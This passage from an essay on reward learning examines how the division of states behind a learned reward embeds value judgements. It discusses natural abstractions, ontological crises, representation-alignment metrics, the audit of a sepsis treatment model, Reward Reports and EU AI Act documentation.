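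There is good evidence that divisions have many sources, but it is harder to establish that they are partly values. Experiments on event boundaries don't show that discarded values survive in those boundaries, and Aronowitz knows of no study that has tested this. Some of her cases also look more like oversights. Hamza wants windows that are safe for birds but compares only single and double glazing, although he knows that a visible coating matters more. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent if he regularly failed to consider what matters to birds. But if he chose coated windows as soon as someone reminded him, it would be more natural to conclude that he had cared all along and had asked the wrong question.

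Whichever description is right, a learned reward is often more like Masha than the maze robot, because its division of states may predate the feedback meant to supply its values.

A goal and a division of states can also influence each other. In *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024) define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over possible experiences, and put distributions that the agent ranks equally in one state. Their simulated agent takes 30 random steps along a line, and its goal is to finish near position 2 and avoid position −2. When the target moves to 2.5, reaching it requires a larger policy change than the agent can make at once. The algorithm then adds an intermediate state and ranks it between the agent's usual behaviour and the target, so the limit on policy change alters both the agent's division of states and its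 goal.

### Values about things in a person's model

The earlier results about merging assume that each ground state has a true reward, even if nobody knows it. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) gives a reason to doubt this. People value trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are latent variables in their own models of the world. They care about the real things rather than their estimates of them, so they want a friend to be happy and not just look happy. But a person's model can contain things that don't exist, such as ghosts, and it is unclear how a machine should help someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

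A machine that uses a person's model of the world may make bad predictions. If it uses a more accurate model, that model may not include the things the person cares about. The pointers problem is to find what each concept in the person's model corresponds to in the world, if anything. Watching what people do isn't enough to learn their values, because they may care about strangers whom their choices never affect.

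Natural latents could solve part of this problem. Trees have so much in common that studying one helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. Ghosts have no such pattern, and it is less clear whether fairness or dignity has one.

### What a goal means after the model changes

A single agent can have the same problem when it learns something new. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls it an "ontological crisis" when an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal no longer has a clear meaning. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms, and then adopt quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

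De Blanc's proposed remedy maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average of the old values under that distribution. An algorithm searches for this map, and for one in the opposite direction, so that each model reproduces the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible. This is an approximate form of bisimulation without a reward condition.

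He tested it on an agent that models its world as a corridor with four places and assigns a value of 1 to standing at the right-hand end and 0 to standing anywhere else. The agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and divided the new corridor's middle place about equally between the old corridor's two middle places. As one would hope, standing at the right-hand end was still worth 1 and standing anywhere else was still worth 0.

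Other goals would translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would make that place worth 1 and the new middle place worth about 0.5, although nobody had decided that the middle was half as good. The method can also give two new states the same value because the old model treated them as one. Suppose a coffee robot's old model had one state for a full cup, and its new model separates scalding coffee from lukewarm. If both new states map back to the full cup, both get its old value, even if the person now wants the robot to treat them differently.

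De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and recommends studying how people reinterpret their own values. A reader raised one example from law in the discussion of Wentworth's hypothesis. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, but after the aeroplane was invented, the law changed so that they could no longer forbid flights. The reader thought people's desire to fly had changed the concept. Wentworth replied that the concept had stayed the same and the old rule had defined it poorly. On either account, somebody had to decide how high a landowner's control should reach.

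### Who is responsible for a division?

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a designer doesn't have to invent the right categories but is still responsible for pointing the reward at the right one and for giving the system the sensors and capacity to learn it. If convergence on the same categories depends on the learner, the designer is also responsible for the data, objective and architecture that produced the concept, and can't defend a bad merge of states by claiming that any learner would have made it.

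On Aronowitz's view, people can criticise a division as a value judgement even if nobody intended it as one. An engineer who leaves the distance to the person off the feature list can't dismiss a complaint by calling the list a technical matter. But her view doesn't imply that the division must always change to fit the stated goal. If a robot's categories separate two situations that its owner never thought to distinguish, the owner may have reason to reconsider the goal.

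Wentworth accepts that values affect which abstractions a mind uses, and Aronowitz accepts that some divisions follow natural boundaries in a scene. They disagree mainly about whether values also help determine which divisions are available. Either way, a reward designer has to choose among the available divisions, and that choice depends on what somebody cares about.

### What would count as evidence of convergence?

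Agreement between similar systems is weak evidence that the world determines how states should be divided. Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues for the finding that modern neural networks largely converge on common internal representations, but similar designs and training data could be enough to produce that convergence. Better evidence would come from systems with different sensors, designs and objectives whose concepts could still be translated into one another. The most useful test for rewards would be to construct inputs that score as high as possible on one system's concept, then check whether people and other systems still apply the concept to them.

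Evidence against convergence would include systems that predict equally well but whose concepts can't be translated into one another, or a concept that changes as a model grows. The differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models don't settle whether their concepts differ, because two models can share a concept and score it differently.

Wentworth originally planned to calculate the abstractions in simulated worlds and check whether trained models learn them. In an early follow-up that used random networks of linked variables, two distant groups of 110 variables shared only about three to ten dimensions of information. This result supports the claim that compact summaries exist, but it provides little evidence about human concepts, since people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

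*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) observes that work on natural latents usually relies on examples such as gas, dogs and biased coins, and rarely considers loyalty or goodness, although concepts like these matter most for rewards. It proposes test cases ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. One reader suggested adding honesty, and gave the example of an ant trap. The trap deceives the ants, but few people would call the person who set it dishonest, perhaps because people don't regard ants as partners in communication. A machine could understand everything about the trap and still classify setting it as dishonest.

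## How can the choice of abstraction be audited, and by whom?

People and training processes choose the states behind a learned reward, so other people can check the choice. This involves finding situations that the system treats as alike but people don't, then getting the state description changed. That change depends on who has access to the system and who has authority over its design.

### Comparing a robot's description with a person's

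In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues set four requirements for a robot's representation:

- It captures everything relevant to the task, so that the person's true reward is realizable.
- It leaves out irrelevant details, which could lead the robot to learn accidental correlations.
- People can teach it with little time and effort.
- People can interpret it.

They turn these into a measure of alignment between the robot's representation, φ_R, and the person's own, φ_H:

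alignment = −min Σ ‖F · φ_R(s) − φ_H(s)‖² − λ · (number of dimensions of φ_R).

The sum runs over situations, and the minimum is over all linear maps F, which predict each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's. The first term measures how much of the person's representation the best such map fails to capture. The second term is a penalty of λ, a number the designer sets, for each dimension the robot uses. Bobu and colleagues use linear maps because more complex ones could take a lot of human labelling to fit. They include no separate term for interpretability because they expect it to follow mostly from a good map, which lets the robot show people situations labelled with its estimates of their features.

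Suppose a coffee robot records only the tilt of the cup, while a person cares about the tilt and the cup's distance from them. Each feature is either +1 (above average) or −1 (below average), and there are four situations, one for each combination. The robot's record reproduces the tilt exactly but gives no information about distance, so the best prediction for distance is always 0. The squared errors add up to 4, and the alignment is −4 − λ. If an engineer adds distance, the error disappears and the alignment is −2λ, which is better as long as λ is below 4. Also adding a feature the person doesn't care about, such as the cup's colour, lowers the alignment to −3λ.

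The result depends on which situations the auditor tests and on the units used. If the sample contains only the situation where both features are +1 and the one where both are −1, tilt predicts distance perfectly and the tilt-only robot seems to have no gap. If distance varies by only ±0.1 on the auditor's scale, the error falls from 4 to 0.04. A λ of 0.05 is then enough to give the tilt-only robot the better score, although it has no more information about the person than before.

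The score can also be poor when the robot hasn't merged anything. If the robot records the coordinates of its hand and of the person, those are enough to calculate the distance between them, but no weighted sum of the coordinates equals that distance. Repeating the comparison with a more flexible map would help show whether the information is missing or only hard to use.

### Whose representation is the standard?

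The formula needs φ_H, which nobody can observe directly. In the comparisons that Bobu and colleagues reproduce, the researchers had defined the true features themselves. In one, features that an expert taught one at a time had about a third of the alignment error of the raw input, but much of this advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy, as they were with novice teachers. In another, encoders trained with human supervision were better aligned than the raw input, unless they had too little supervision. These results support teaching the representation directly, but they don't show how well an auditor could measure alignment with a real person. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no practical method for finding the representation that maximises their formula.

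With a real person, someone has to ask which features matter and then collect values for them. That person may forget the laptop, just as the engineer did, and methods for detecting neglected features also start from a list. People may notice a feature only when something goes wrong.

Different people will list different features. Bobu and colleagues suggest combining everyone's representations, aligning the robot with each person separately, or starting with the combined representation and adapting it to each user. If one resident cares about tilt and the laptop and another about noise and personal space, the combined representation has four features. This keeps the second resident's concerns from being left out, but it doesn't determine how much noise is acceptable to keep a cup level.

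When a person's representation differs from a robot's, the person's may be the one that needs to change. For example, a robot with a thermometer can detect that the coffee is scalding when the person can't. Bobu and colleagues propose that robots also teach people about relevant features, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate and not automatically a fault in the robot.

### Asking people about two situations in the same cell

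An auditor can look for bad merges without working out a person's whole representation. The auditor collects many situations, finds pairs that φ maps to the same description, and asks people whether the robot should treat the two differently. Asking only whether the two look different would produce false alarms, because people can see that one cup is red and another blue without caring about the color.

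Auditing the choice of abstraction remains mostly a proposal. Bobu and colleagues call for methods that let people detect a misaligned representation, and note that some researchers have begun building tools to inspect and correct representations before deployment. They also describe experiments in which a person does a task through an interface that changes with the robot's current representation. If the person can still do the task well, the representation presumably contains what matters for it. Researchers have used this method to train representations, but it could also be used to audit them.

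The rarer the bad merges are, the more pairs an audit has to check. If people would object to a share q of the merged pairs, the chance that a random sample of n pairs includes none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1%, that chance is about 5% with 300 pairs. If ten people judge each pair and each answer takes five seconds, this is about four hours of work in total. If people would object to only one merged pair in 10,000, the same assurance takes 30,000 pairs and over 400 hours.

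Rare merges matter because training can make a rare situation common, as in the cell with one good state and one bad one. So it would make sense to draw some pairs from situations that the trained policy brings about. The people judging the pairs also need more information than the system has. If they see only the robot's camera image, a hand in front of an object will still look like a grasp.

### When the encoder is opaque

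Neural encoders make this check harder because they rarely give two situations exactly the same vector. An auditor has to decide how close two vectors must be to count as the same, and a steep enough scoring function could still give very close vectors different scores.

An auditor who sees only the final scores can conclude less. Different scores for two situations show that the system distinguishes them. Equal scores, for example in tests of a chatbot reward model's whole vocabulary, could mean that φ merges the situations or that g gives their difference no weight.

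A more informative test is to try to teach the missing distinction. The auditor freezes φ, fits a new scoring function to people's answers about that distinction, and tests it on new examples. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the coffee robot's encoder records the person's position. If a flexible scoring function can't do better than chance with plenty of examples, the encoder has probably dropped the position. If the scoring function succeeds, the old reward could have expressed the distinction but either never learned it or gave it the wrong weight.

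This test doesn't require anyone to understand what each number in the encoder means, so opacity doesn't rule out an audit. But the developer has to give the auditor access to the encoder's output, and a successful test on one difference is no evidence about differences that nobody thought to try.

### Using experts' decisions and redrawn cells

Where experts have made many decisions, an auditor can look for groups within the same abstract state that the experts treat differently. Sepsis researchers did this when they compared doses for patients with and without septic shock in the same state. The check can't find a difference that doctors overlook, and some differences in treatment may come from habit instead of medical need.

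Researchers have also tried redrawing the cells. In sepsis, starting the clustering from different points changed most of the recommendations. Such instability is a warning, but stable recommendations can still be unsafe. If every version of the coffee robot's description leaves out the person, all of them may lead to the same path past the person's shoulder. A useful test therefore also changes which measurements the description includes.

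### Reviewing simulated patients

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, describe a way for clinicians to check a treatment model against patients' records. They rebuilt the AI Clinician, with its 750 clusters, from its published code and 20,090 intensive-care admissions. To find suspicious cases, they looked for states where the policy recommended far more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave and, separately, for patients whom the model expected to do much better than they did.

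For each selected patient, the model simulated five possible courses under its own policy. The reviewers compared these with the patient's actual vital signs, treatment and medical notes. When something looked wrong, they searched the whole dataset for the same fault.

The first patient was a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery. For patients in her state, doctors most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid, about enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressors. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor, but she went home in good condition without that treatment. Her notes recorded signs of fluid in the lungs, and her doctors were giving her drugs to remove fluid, so following the recommendation would probably have increased her risk of fluid overload.

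The policy seems to have chosen this treatment because the only six patients in the records who received it in that state all survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 (92%) survived. If the rare treatment had the same survival rate, there would be about a 60% chance of all six patients surviving, so their survival is very weak evidence that it works better.

The second patient had collapsed, and doctors later found advanced lung cancer. He died after he, his family and the doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. In all five simulations, he survived for at least 90 days, although fluids and vasopressors would have done little to treat the tumour. Ji and colleagues suggest that the model may have lacked information about the first patient's surgery and the second patient's cancer. The reviewers could notice this because the notes contained details missing from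 the states.

### From two patients to the whole model

The search of the full dataset found problems beyond these two patients. Among stays that ended in survival and discharge, the patient was still on vasopressors at the end in 4.9% of those in the training data and 52.8% of those in the simulations. Doctors would normally wean a patient off these drugs and then observe the patient before discharge. Ji and colleagues suspect that the four-hour blocks contributed, because a brief dose early in the final block would count as treatment at discharge.

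Simulated stays also ended too early. The designers had cut stays off after 20 blocks and attached the patient's 90-day outcome as if the stay had ended there. The model could not represent that every remaining stay ended at the twentieth block, so it overestimated the chance that a stay would end earlier. Ji and colleagues found that the distribution of simulated stay lengths was wrong, even though the average was about right, as the AI Clinician's developers had pointed out.

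The first patient's treatment also fit a pattern. In the 100 states where doctors had least often chosen the policy's preferred treatment, they had chosen it an average of 6.4 times per state. The usual treatment in 99 of those states included no vasopressors, but the policy recommended them in 87. This error differs from the undertreatment that much of the earlier criticism of sepsis models was about.

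Ji and colleagues say that individual cases don't prove that a model is faulty. Their analysis of the full dataset is stronger evidence, but they didn't rebuild the model with better states and test whether the problems went away. The review also found several causes, including scarce data and how the designers had cut off the records. A strange simulated patient therefore doesn't by itself show that the abstraction caused the problem.

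How cases are chosen limits what the reviewers can find. If the policy and the doctors make the same mistake, and the model predicts the result accurately, neither selection rule would flag it. The method also needs a model that can simulate what happens next. For a learned reward, a similar review could show people the highest-scoring trajectories, along with information that the system's description leaves out.

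### Recording what the designers left out

Outsiders could review the AI Clinician because its code and a suitable hospital dataset were available. For many systems, they can't even find out which information the designers used. In the policy paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue that designers should record such decisions before deployment. They group the risks of reinforcement learning under four design choices: how far ahead a system plans, how designers define its reward, which states and actions they specify, and how several learning agents interact.

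The paper calls the third choice "pruning information". At a four-way stop, for example, a self-driving car might use only its distance from other vehicles and ignore pedestrians' gaze, drivers' hand signals and horns. This makes the task easier to learn, but other people on the road may have to adapt to a car that doesn't respond to their usual signals.

The paper also discusses Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone for its Autopilot software, while Waymo used cameras, radar and laser sensors. Tesla argued that cameras were at least as good as human eyesight and made the engineering simpler. According to the paper, Tesla didn't document how the change affected following distance, safety or costs, so outsiders couldn't evaluate it. The paper criticizes this lack of evidence but doesn't establish that cameras alone were the wrong choice.

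Gilbert and colleagues recommend removing parts of a reward one at a time to see how behaviour changes. They warn that several definitions may still work technically while reflecting different views of what the system is for. To address this, they propose a public record that regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups can examine, and that people can use to challenge a design in court.

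### A Reward Report for a chatbot

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a six-section report template. Designers are supposed to update the report as the system and its effects change. One example covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. The researchers compiled that report from public documents with help from Meta's team.

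| Section | What it covers | Example from the BlenderBot 3 report |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when, and how to contact them | Meta AI runs it, but there seems to be no single contact for feedback |
| Optimisation intent | Goals, performance measures and known failures | Users can vote messages up or down, but some measures of success remain undecided |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, what the system explains and how people can object | Users can see whether a reply used an internet search, but can object only through votes and feedback |
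| Implementation | Rewards, states, measurements, algorithms and data | The answer about states doesn't describe any, and the answer about measurement is blank |
| Evaluation | Tests, their results and how far to trust them | Paid workers held 15-message conversations, which may be too short to resemble real use |
| System maintenance | When to update the report, and a log of changes | Meta hadn't published a retraining schedule |

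The question closest to the choice of abstraction is in the implementation section and asks for a description of the system's states, observations and actions. The answer for BlenderBot 3 is only that people use the chatbot online on personal computers. Even so, a blank or evasive answer in a standard place is easier to notice than a detail missing from a long technical paper.

The feedback form discussed in the evaluation section contains an abstraction. A user who disliked a message could call it spam, off topic, rude or nonsensical, or choose "other". A reply that was accurate and polite but unnatural and off-putting had no category of its own, so an auditor who counted only the named complaints would miss it.

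The report also compared users' judgments with those of paid workers, who agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. For a smaller version of the chatbot, workers were much more likely than users to call disliked messages off topic, while users were more likely to call them rude. Replacing the users with paid workers would therefore have changed which faults the audit found.

Designers who use the template are expected to run one of the checks described above where possible, by comparing behaviour under different definitions of states, observations and actions. But filling in the template takes time, and the first version can soon be out of date. According to the project's website, Reward Reports, many questions remain about how well the framework applies to different systems.

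### A report that someone can act on

Another of the example reports, about an invented traffic system, shows what could happen if outsiders had some power over the design. California's transport department runs a system that guides automated cars near a motorway exit to prevent stop-and-go traffic. At each moment the reward is

25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 · Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0),

where v is the overall speed of traffic in metres per second and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between automated car i and the vehicle ahead.

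Suppose v is the average speed and every gap is at least one second. If all vehicles travel at 20 metres per second, the reward is 20. It is also 20 if four-fifths of them travel at 22.5 and the rest, all diesel lorries, travel at 10. The formula gives the same reward to a small delay for everyone and a large delay for one group.

In the invented history, the system slows diesel vehicles down. Early versions of the report mention the effect, but the report doesn't list it as a known failure until version 0.6, after complaints from the public. The city governments of Oakland and Berkeley can challenge the system's performance every six weeks, and a task force represents diesel drivers. The task force can consider either retraining the controller or restricting diesel vehicles on residential streets in a neighbouring city, which would change the drivers' behaviour to suit the system.

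Gilbert and colleagues invented this case to illustrate their template, so it isn't evidence that reports lead to better designs. It does show that the BlenderBot 3 report lacks the regular meetings and formal right to object that the cities have, since chatbot users have only a button. Without some right of this kind, a report can accurately describe a bad merge for years without leading to any change.

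### Documentation under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in medicine and hiring. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include the key design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the system is designed to optimise.

Leaving the person's position out of a robot's state seems to be a key design choice, but the annex doesn't specifically require a list of situations that the system treats as alike. A developer could describe every feature it included and say little about the ones it left out. The documentation is also meant for regulators and the bodies that assess products, so people affected by the system may never see it.

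The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for those in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The Commission's 2021 draft left some technical decisions to the developer's discretion. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) cites this as an example of a rule that postpones disputes about values instead of resolving them. An official can check that a developer has given a reason for leaving something out, but someone still has to judge whether the reason is good enough.

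### Who settles a disputed feature?

Dobbe and colleagues distinguish between a standard that a system hasn't learned yet and a question on which people have no agreed standard. More feedback can help with the first but can't be relied on to solve the second, because there may be no shared answer for the system to learn.

They describe the choice of features as a dilemma. Designers can leave out something that people have good reason to argue about, or include it in a form that prevents some people from objecting effectively. The coffee robot needs to track people's positions to keep hot drinks away from them. One resident may want this protection, while another may object to a camera that follows them around the kitchen. An alignment score could show that the robot doesn't record the second resident's position, but it couldn't show whether the robot should record it.

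Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, both options matter a great deal and are similarly important, but neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. The choice between safety and privacy may be one. Averaging the residents' ratings would hide the decision about how to compare the two.

In their view, developers should identify these disputes but not settle them for everyone else. The people affected need ways to object while the design can still change, and again after deployment. They also need either a realistic way to leave or real influence over the system. Unlike the coffee robot's owner, a visitor who walks past its arm can't switch the robot off, so the visitor has more need of rules that the owner and the developer must follow.

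This handles disagreement better than asking one expert to define the correct features, but it is a framework rather than a tested procedure. Dobbe and colleagues recognise that including more people can make a decision harder to reach, and they don't give a general rule for how much disagreement should stop a project. A company could also consult people and then keep the design it had already chosen.

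They do insist that not building the system should remain an option if people can't agree. In the kitchen, a less drastic answer may be to have the robot deliver coffee only to a fixed counter behind a barrier, which would protect people from the hot cup without a camera tracking them. But the residents can choose this only if they learn about the problem before someone installs the arm.
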